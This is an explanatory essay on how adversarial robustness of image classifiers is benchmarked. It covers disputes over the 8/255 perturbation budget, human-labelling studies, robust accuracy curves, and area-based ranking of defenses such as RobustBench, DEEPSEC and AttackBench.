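Croce and Hein list three CIFAR-10 networks separately, under a budget of 0.031, probably because they compare each result with the accuracy reported in the defense's own paper, and a fair comparison requires the same ε. One of the three, a well-known form of adversarial training called TRADES, fell from a reported accuracy of 56.43% to 53.08%. Another, "k-winners-take-all", fell from 52.4% to 18.50%.

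Budgets of 8/255 and 0.031 differ by about a tenth of a grey level. Mądry and colleagues' network loses 43 points of accuracy between a budget of zero and 8/255, or about 5.4 points per grey level. At that average rate, testing it at 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise its score by about half a point. That is tiny compared with the collapse of k-winners-take-all, but it is larger than the gap between two neighbours in Croce and Hein's list, at 49.25% and 49.12%.

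### The charge that 8/255 is too large

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) call changes of 8/255 unrealistically strong. They argue that a defender could easily detect such changes, so an attack using them would seldom succeed in practice.

To test this, they attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and then tried to detect the altered images. Their detector measures an image's spectrum, the strengths of its wave patterns. A simple statistical model, either logistic regression or a random forest, learns from examples which combinations of strengths indicate an attack. One version of the detector uses only the image, and another also uses the network's internal signals.

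The table gives their AutoAttack results for the version that uses only the image. In each pair, the first figure is for logistic regression and the second for the random forest. Lorenz and colleagues do not report false alarms, so the last column is calculated from their F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. The calculation assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked test images, which fits their figures closely.

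| Budget | Attack succeeded | Detector missed | Succeeded and missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 7%; 0% | 7%; 0% | 10%; 8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 16%; 0.3% | 16%; 0.3% | 18%; 16% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 32%; 10% | 30%; 10% | 29%; 28% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 44%; 26% | 25%; 15% | 37%; 38% |

The detector works well at 8/255 and poorly at 1/255, where it flags more than a third of clean images and still misses many attacks. An attacker who wants to fool the network without being caught does best at 1/255 or 2/255. The minimum-norm attacks DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner did even better. Both always fooled the network, and the detector missed about half of their images, which is no better than guessing.

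These results show that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who has to avoid a detector, but Croce and Hein did not design it for that purpose. RobustBench measures how often a classifier errs when an attacker can make the worst permitted change, whether or not that change is detectable. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could keep to changes of 2/255 and, by Lorenz and colleagues' figures, get 30% of images past the logistic regression. The high detection rate at 8/255 reflects how AutoAttack uses its budget and is little evidence of what an attacker could do within it.

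Using an undefended network also makes the budget look more excessive than it is. Every attack on that network had already succeeded at 4/255, so the other four grey levels only made the changes easier to detect. An attacker may need those levels against a defended network. The 2024 record holder still classified almost three-quarters of images correctly when AutoAttack could use all eight.

The detector had advantages too. It apparently learned from examples of the attack it would face, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Feature squeezing also did well under similar conditions until attackers adapted to it.

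Lorenz and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier to detect as images get larger, so results from CIFAR-10 may not carry over to realistic pictures. On ImageNet images at 8/255, the random forest missed 11% of attacks when the images were 32 pixels wide, but fewer than 1% at 128 pixels. But RobustBench's ImageNet budget is 4/255, and at that budget the random forest missed 17% of attacks on 128-pixel images and the logistic regression missed 42%. The versions that used the network's internal signals missed less than 2%.

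They argue more persuasively that an overly strong benchmark could discourage useful work. A defense that stopped every attack at 2/255 but none at 8/255 would score zero on RobustBench, though it might protect a system whose operators could detect larger changes. This is a good reason to report results at smaller budgets as well, but it does not show that 8/255 breaks RobustBench's own rule. That rule concerns whether an image keeps its true label, and a computer may easily detect changes to a picture of a horse that still looks exactly like a horse.

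### When people change the label

Only people can test that rule. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 violates it for a substantial share of digits. For each of 100 random test digits, the researchers searched the data for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

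Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. At a budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. People all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

If the budget is larger than the smallest change that makes people see a different digit in an image, a classifier can get a perfect score only by giving the altered image a label that people would call wrong. One certified defense was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed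 with people 12% of the time. The proof guarantees only that the classifier keeps the original label, even when people now see a different digit.

These results also cast doubt on Binary ABS, which had classified more than half of attacked digits correctly at 0.4. When people saw an altered digit at that budget as a new digit, Binary ABS gave the same label as they did only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. The rounding in Binary ABS probably restored the original digit. Its high accuracy at 0.4 therefore came partly from keeping the original label on digits that had really changed.

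Reducing the budget helps, but does not remove the conflict. Networks trained at budgets below 0.1 still agreed with people less often on these images than an undefended network did. The norm also has no easy replacement. The researchers prove that building a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A program with such a measure could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

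### Human accuracy at 8/255

MNIST budgets are a poor guide to CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is about a tenth as large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* cites earlier evidence that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are at least three times the RobustBench budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the 8/255 budget itself, using the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record-setting network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, recorded whether their confidence was high or low, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

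The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming the people would have correctly labelled the other 7,371 images, which they were not shown. They had separately predicted, from hundreds of training runs, that the accuracy of networks like theirs would level off near 90% however much computing power and data went into training. They take the agreement between the two figures as evidence that the limit comes from the images.

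People would have made some of these errors without an attack. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and this study used ones that were hard for a strong network. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. People must have misread about 11% of the clean versions if that means 25 percentage points, or about 15% if it means a quarter of the clean accuracy. Those errors would account for three or four of the 9.5 points between human accuracy and 100%.

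Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the images that no longer clearly showed their original class. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. On 39% of these, or about 3% of the full test set, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had apparently turned these images into recognisable pictures of another class. The other invalid images were mostly too unclear to label.

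They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The idea is sensible, but they looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, which favors the network. People may also see a different class in some of the 7,371 attacked images that it "correctly" classified. As with the MNIST digits, the original labels of those images would then be wrong, and counting them as correct would make the score too high.

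The 727 images are therefore only a rough guide to how many labels a change of 8/255 can alter. AutoAttack is designed to fool a network, and it misled people only as a side effect. On MNIST at 0.4, a person deliberately changing labels succeeded more than twice as often as the automatic method, and nobody in this study tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10. The study also used only three labellers, all from the team that trained the network, which is too few to settle the matter. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and have put some of the images in a public online quiz.

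The share of invalid images also depends on which network is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that people are more easily fooled by images made to fool robust networks than by images made to fool ordinary ones. Faint noise doesn't fool a robust network, so an attacker has to add something that resembles another class. Attacks at 8/255 may therefore have nearly always preserved the correct label in 2017, and done so less often as defenses improved.

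### The charge that norm budgets are too narrow

Other critics say that a norm budget leaves out most of what real attackers do, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued about norm limits in general. Croce and colleagues partly agree, describing robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient" and listing alternatives such as shifting or rotating the image and changing its colours. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, but it measures average accuracy under damage not designed to fool the classifier.

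Raising ε would not address this criticism. An L∞ budget large enough to allow a one-pixel sideways shift of a high-contrast picture would also let the attacker turn every image grey. No single value of ε can satisfy both groups of critics, because the norm is too loose for some changes and too strict for others.

Some researchers have therefore replaced the norm with a perceptual distance, which compares the internal signals that two images produce in a neural network, but they still have to choose a limit. Liang and colleagues examined a defense trained with this distance and tested at a limit of 0.5. They found a successful attack well below 0.5 for each of 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and concluded that 0.5 was too large to be reasonable. Their results show that the defense fails at 0.5. To establish that the limit is too large, they would have needed to show that people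 no longer recognise the altered images.

### What a defensible budget would have to show

Justifying a budget first requires evidence of how people see the data set in question. Researchers would alter its test images at several budgets, ask people with no stake in the result to label them, and report how often the labels change at each budget. The same people should also label the clean images, so that images that were already hard to read don't count against the budget. The altered images should come from attacks on the most robust networks available and from deliberate attempts to change what people see, since both can reveal problems that attacks on an ordinary network miss. Whoever chooses a budget can then state the highest score a classifier could reach without contradicting people's labels.

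Human labels cannot set a minimum budget, because a budget of zero leaves every label unchanged. The minimum has to come from the purpose of the test. If the benchmark represents a real system, its designers could base ε on the smallest change that the system's other checks would catch. If it exists to compare training methods, the budget has to be large enough for their scores to differ. A budget of 8/255 is large enough for that, since the CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's table scored from 0% to 60% at that budget.

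On CIFAR-10, 8/255 has only part of this support. It separates strong defenses from weak ones, and most attacked images still seem to show the same object. A score of 74% is far enough below the estimated human score of 90% to leave room for progress. But about 7% of the attacked images in the one human study were invalid, and the 2024 record beat the previous best by only about 3 points. A lead that small could depend partly on how the two networks classify images that people cannot label.

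## How accuracy curves across budgets became the expected evidence

Anyone who ranks defenses at a single budget has to justify that budget. Researchers can avoid part of the argument by measuring robust accuracy at many budgets and plotting the results. A reader who thinks 8/255 is too large can then look at 2/255 instead. Carlini and colleagues recommended these robust accuracy curves in 2019, and several groups have since shown that the ranking of defenses can change with the budget. The best-known leaderboard, RobustBench, still ranks defenses at one budget.

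### Computing a curve

With a minimum-norm attack, an evaluator can compute robust accuracy at every budget from one run per image by sorting the sizes of the successful changes.

Each run of a fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether the attack succeeds at one ε. The simplest way to draw a curve is to rerun the attack at each budget, which takes 16 runs per image for a 16-point curve. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image instead, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used one in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. Finding the smallest successful budget between 1 and 16 grey levels this way takes four or five runs. The evaluator starts at 8, then tries 4 if the attack succeeds or 12 if it fails, and keeps narrowing the range in the same way.

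The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at a budget of 4 would also succeed at 8. But PGD sometimes gets stuck at the larger budget. The search then moves up to 12 and never tries 4, which makes the accuracy curve too high. Running the attack at every budget and keeping the smallest successful one for each image avoids this error but takes longer.

Some papers plot attack success instead of accuracy, and the success rate is not always 100% minus the accuracy. For attacks in which any wrong answer counts, Dong and colleagues measure success only among images that the classifier gets right before the attack. If it gets 90 of 100 clean images right and still gets 45 of those right under attack, its accuracy under attack is 45% and the attack's success rate is 50%, not 55%.

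### Two defenses that change places

Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs on the same five images against two models. In units of 1/255, the smallest successful changes are 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11 for model A, and 3, 6, 14, 18 and 24 for model B. The table shows each model's accuracy at a few budgets.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 60% |
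| 10/255 | 20% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 40% |
| 24/255 | 0% | 0% |

Model A's accuracy is 40 points higher than model B's at 8/255 and 60 points lower at 12/255. Model A's accuracy drops steeply, as the Madry MNIST model's did, while attacks on model B succeed on some images at small budgets but on others only at much larger ones, as with Binary ABS.

The area under each curve is the average, across images, of the smallest change that fools the model, because each image adds a strip one-fifth high and as long as its smallest change. This average is 9.8 for model A and 13 for model B. By this measure B is more robust, even though it is far behind A at 8/255.

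Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that such reversals can follow almost any pattern. For any two lists of budgets with no budget in common, some data distribution and pair of classifiers exist for which one classifier makes fewer errors at every budget on the first list and the other makes fewer at every budget on the second. The proof relies on data constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often the ranking of real defenses reverses.

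### From malware detectors to image classifiers

Security researchers were varying the attacker's strength in this way before most of the disputes over image defenses began. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Their attacker could alter a file up to a maximum distance from the original, and they raised that distance to simulate stronger attackers. The attack took small steps along the gradient and moved the file back within the limit whenever a step exceeded it, much as PGD does with images. The researchers wanted designers to see how each detector's performance declined under attack before choosing one.

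Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or costs. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message stops making sense. If the horizontal axis counts changed words, someone who knows that limit can find the accuracy at that point on the curve. An L∞ change of 8/255 has no comparable link to an attacker's effort or costs, so the same kind of plot is less conclusive for images.

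The PDF study built on a general framework for measuring how a classifier's performance declines under attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) describe it in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, with examples from three applications. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the plot of performance against attack strength a "security evaluation curve". Any measure of attack strength can be used, such as the size of the changes to an input or the number of harmful examples an attacker has added to the training data.

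Researchers who worked on image defenses valued the curve mainly as a way to catch faulty attacks. Carlini and colleagues included it in their 2019 list of checks for severe flaws. They asked evaluators to check that accuracy never rises with the budget, and to keep increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with an unlimited budget must succeed on every image, so a curve that levels off above zero shows that the attack is faulty.

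An accuracy curve that stops at too small a budget can leave out the evidence, as Sabre's would have if its plot had ended before 0.5. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance for evaluators who want a single number from an unlimited attack.

They also caution that no item on their list is necessary or sufficient. Some useless defenses would probably pass every check, while some of the strongest known at the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all. They treated the curve as a diagnostic tool, and later researchers proposed it as the main way to compare defenses.

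### DEEPSEC's average over threat models

Averaging over many attacks also avoids relying on one budget, but it can be very misleading. DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues' platform for comparing attacks and defenses, gave each defense an average score over many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objects that this average combines different threat models. No real attacker would choose attacks at random, but a score of 60% describes an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%), then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, and then fails 60% of the time.

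An average can also hide a complete failure. If a defense keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth, its average is 81%, but an attacker would use the tenth. According to Carlini, DEEPSEC's highest average on CIFAR-10 went to a form of adversarial training that had proved weaker than the method of Mądry and colleagues against earlier attacks in every norm. Averaging may not be the only reason, because he also found that DEEPSEC had trained its version of the Mądry defense for 20 passes through the data instead of 83 and had used too small a network.

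DEEPSEC's budgets were also a problem. It tested CIFAR-10 defenses at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit, and went as high as 0.6 in other tests. At 0.6, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.6 and lower a white one to 0.4, which is enough not only to turn the image grey but to draw a faint version of any other picture. Yet on MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that an attack succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. Drawing the curve and applying the 2019 checks would have shown that something was wrong with the attack.

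Carlini's critique also shows why every point on a plot should be measured on the same set of images. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for a one-step attack on an adversarially trained network and 16.3% for the stronger, iterative version. It calculated the 39% from only the 134 images that had fooled an undefended network, but the 16.3% from all 1,000. The iterative attack actually fooled the defense on 163 images and the one-step attack on about 52.

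The objection to averaging over norms also applies to VOneNet's headline numbers, which average results over six attacks in three norms. But Dapello and colleagues also published curves for each norm, so readers can see those results separately.

### Where published curves cross

Dong and colleagues tested 16 defenses with 15 attacks and used accuracy curves as their main evidence. Their best-known example compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. The TRADES network is more accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. They conclude that a comparison at one budget cannot show that one method is better than another, and they "strongly advise" researchers to report curves.

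The example is weaker than it looks because 0.15 is about 38 grey levels, and a change of 32 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. The Mądry network's lead at 0.15 may therefore be on pictures that no longer show their original subject. At 8/255, TRADES was clearly ahead under BIM, with 56.8% accuracy against the Mądry network's 48.3%. Dong and colleagues do not say exactly where the two curves cross, and a crossing at 15 grey levels would be much more relevant than one at 35.

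Risse and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network with two convolutional layers, and found reversals at smaller budgets. They report error rather than accuracy, so their curves rise with the budget. The table shows some of their results converted to accuracy under L∞ attacks.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
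| Margin training plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Margin training pushes the border between classes away from the training images, and the robust-loss method builds robustness into the quantity that training minimises. Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, though only by a point. Papers on CIFAR-10 use all three budgets, so a researcher could have chosen any of them in good faith and reached a different ranking. But these networks were weak by later standards, and even the best classified only 27% of images correctly at 8/255.

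A curve can also show that a defense fits its training budget too closely. Risse and colleagues plotted accuracy curves for networks trained with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, and the curves bent near 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough from each image to pass the test at that budget. They note that plotting a curve does not prevent this but lets readers see it.

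### What papers and leaderboards report

The advice spread slowly. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five at a few budgets, and only five across a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a certified radius for every image and so gives a curve with no extra work.

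A more recent paper, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), shows a clear benefit of testing at several budgets. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Their method, SIP-AT, trains with attacks that leave the most informative parts of each image unchanged, so that the network can still learn from fine detail there, but the test attacks may change any pixel. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a large network, averaged over five training runs.

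| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| SIP-AT | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

SIP-AT is ahead at 1/255 but behind at 2/255. A leaderboard with a budget of 8/255 would show only that it is nine points worse, and a paper that tested only at 1/255 would show only that it is better. Redgrave and Czajka describe their method's accuracy at the larger budgets as comparable or improved. That is true for a smaller network in the same study, on which SIP-AT came first at every budget, but it is generous for a nine-point loss. Readers can check the description because the paper reports results at all four budgets.

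Four points were enough to show this crossing, though they do not make a full curve. They also took much less compute than a fine grid would, since each point requires another complete run of AutoAttack.

### Scoring the area under the curve

Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so some researchers reduce each curve to the area under it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this to compare attacks rather than defenses. On any one network, a stronger attack finds smaller changes, which lowers the curve and reduces the area under it. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and stopped each one after a fixed number of passes through the network, so that slow attacks gained no advantage from extra computation.

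Nobody knows the smallest harmful change for each image, so Cinà and colleagues use the smallest change that any of their attacks found. Together, these changes form the curve of an imaginary best attack. An attack's score is

(a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where a is the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The product a · ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

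If model B's changes of 3, 6, 14, 18 and 24 are the smallest known, the best curve has an area of 13. A weaker attack that finds 5, 6, 20, 18 and 24 has a curve with an area of 14.6. Since a · ε₀ is 24, the weaker attack scores (24 − 14.6)/(24 − 13) = 9.4/11, or about 0.85. Both attacks leave 60% accuracy at 8/255, but at 16/255 the weaker attack still leaves 60% while the better one leaves 40%.

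Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing raw areas between networks, because clean accuracy affects the area. Suppose one network has 95% clean accuracy and withstands changes of up to 8/255 on every image it gets right. Its area is 7.6, in units of 1/255. A network with 80% clean accuracy would have the same area if it withstood changes of up to 9.5/255, but the two networks would suit different users.

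Scionis and colleagues nevertheless rank defenses by area, and measure every network's area up to the same budget. For each image, they take the largest change that any defense in their collection withstood. These values give the curve of an imaginary best defense, which they call the defense frontier. A defense's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is its area divided by the area under the frontier. If the five images come in the same order for models A and B, the frontier values are 9, 9, 14, 18 and 24, which average 14.8. Model A scores 9.8/14.8, or 66%, and model B scores 13/14.8, or 88%.

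This index divides every defense's area by the same number, so the frontier affects the scores but not their order. The index ranks defenses the same way as the average size of the smallest change that fools them. That average is easier to understand than DEEPSEC's because it uses a single norm and the strongest attack found for each image.

### Rank changes among 30 defenses

Scionis and colleagues applied their method to 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each. They also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how much the rankings depend on the budget. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as the budget varied. In L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

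Ranks can exaggerate small differences. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, fourteen of the CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies between 58% and 71%, so a drop of less than four points can move a network down five places. The collection also mixes networks trained for different norms, which makes their accuracy curves more likely to cross. One network trained for L1, L2 and L∞ together has 58.9% accuracy at 0.5, over 11 points below a network trained only for L∞, but it has the higher accuracy of the two at larger budgets.

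In L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks, both ImageNet, that changes order beyond the usual budget. One leads by nearly nine points at 4/255 but falls behind at larger budgets. Since all ten ImageNet networks changed rank in L∞, most of the rank changes presumably happen at budgets below 4/255, where differences in clean accuracy matter a lot.

On CIFAR-10 in L∞, ranking networks by their area scores instead of by accuracy at 8/255 moves no network more than two places, excluding three that have no accuracy left at 8/255 and come last either way. In L2, the same switch lifts a network trained to resist L1 changes from 14th place to third. The case against ranking by one budget is therefore strong for L2 but much weaker for L∞ on CIFAR-10, where most of the disputes over budgets have taken place.

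The order changes at the top, where the network with the largest L∞ area on CIFAR-10 has 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, slightly below two others at 67.9% and 67.8%. Because its area is larger, it must be more accurate than both at some other budgets. If those budgets are above 8/255, L∞ has more reversals than the single pair that Scionis and colleagues mention.

Each curve covers only one norm. The same network ranks first in L∞ but 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. The network that rose to third in L2 ranks 16th in L∞. Plotting accuracy over every L∞ budget can still miss a weakness to L1 or L2 changes, as the MNIST results of Schott and colleagues showed.

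### The curve depends on the attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and testing at more budgets does not tighten that bound. Dong and colleagues' results for ADP, the ensemble trained for diversity, show how loose the bound can be. The table gives ADP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under four attacks, next to that of the Mądry network.

| Attack | ADP | Mądry network |
|---|---|---|
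| FGSM, one step | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| MIM, iterative | 16.7% | 50.9% |
| BIM, iterative | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| NATTACK, no gradients | 2.4% | 48.6% |

The two defenses appear equal at this budget when tested only with FGSM. Each stronger attack lowers ADP's accuracy further, and Tramèr and colleagues later reduced it to zero at less than a third of the budget. A smooth, falling curve from FGSM would not have revealed this weakness.

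Sometimes an accuracy curve is so high that the attack must be at fault. Dong and colleagues also tested random self-ensemble, a defense that adds noise inside the network. Under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, the median change needed to fool it was 0.293, or about 75 grey levels. Most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable under noise of 0.2, so no classifier should withstand changes that large. Under BIM, with gradients averaged over the noise, the median was 0.018. They attribute the high NES figure to the defense's random outputs, which made the estimated gradients useless.

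They recommend a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. They consider a defense that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10. Athalye and colleagues would disagree, since they argue that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing power. Both groups could accept using the second curve to check whether an attack ran long enough. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack was too short, as it was for adversarial logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the result doesn't change.

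Computation limits how good the curves can be. Scionis and colleagues offer sets of minimum-norm attacks that use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network for each image. AutoAttack took between 192 and 6,691 passes on their 13 test networks to measure accuracy at one L∞ budget. Their largest set therefore gives a whole curve with roughly twice as many passes as AutoAttack's maximum for a single point. At the usual L∞ budgets, that set was weaker than AutoAttack by 0.2 percentage points on average, so a researcher interested only in 8/255 has little reason to switch.

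To save computation, they propose rejecting a new defense early if its curve under the attacks that need the least computation already lies below an older defense's curve under the attacks that need the most. Further attacks can only lower the new defense's curve. This is a sensible way to decide what to test next, but it does not prove that the older defense is more robust. The older defense's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new defense's curve. A proof would need a certified lower bound for the older defense above the new one's accuracy under attack.

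Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledge that these attacks cannot fairly evaluate defenses that hide gradients. Many of the defenses at the centre of budget disputes hid their gradients. Thermometer encoding, for instance, would probably have a high accuracy curve under these attacks, and researchers would still have to design an attack for it by hand.

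### Choosing which part of the curve to read

Even an exact curve would not show which budgets matter. Area scores don't settle this either, because they give equal weight to every budget up to some limit, and the choice of limit can change which model scores higher. Model B has the larger area over all budgets, 13 to model A's 9.8, but A leads by 8 to 6.6 when the limit is 8/255. A stays ahead for any limit up to 13/255, so someone who thinks larger changes are irrelevant should prefer A and would be misled by the full area.

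Scionis and colleagues set the limit at the budget where the defense frontier reaches zero. That budget depends on the most resistant test image, and the definition does not keep it small enough for people to still recognise the images. They accept that the area under the curve does not show whether a defense does better at small or large budgets, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

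Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter most, because people overlook small changes. They showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked which had been altered. Participants recognised most of the images attacked at 4/255 and over 80% of those attacked at 8/255, but they did poorly at the smallest budgets. The participants had seen examples of altered images beforehand, so a casual viewer would probably notice less.

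The survey is good evidence for systems in which a person inspects each image, and an attacker there would do best to keep the changes to one or two grey levels. It is much less relevant to a filter that sorts millions of pictures without human review, where an attacker can make any change that leaves the picture usable. For such a filter, accuracy at 8/255 or beyond is the better guide.
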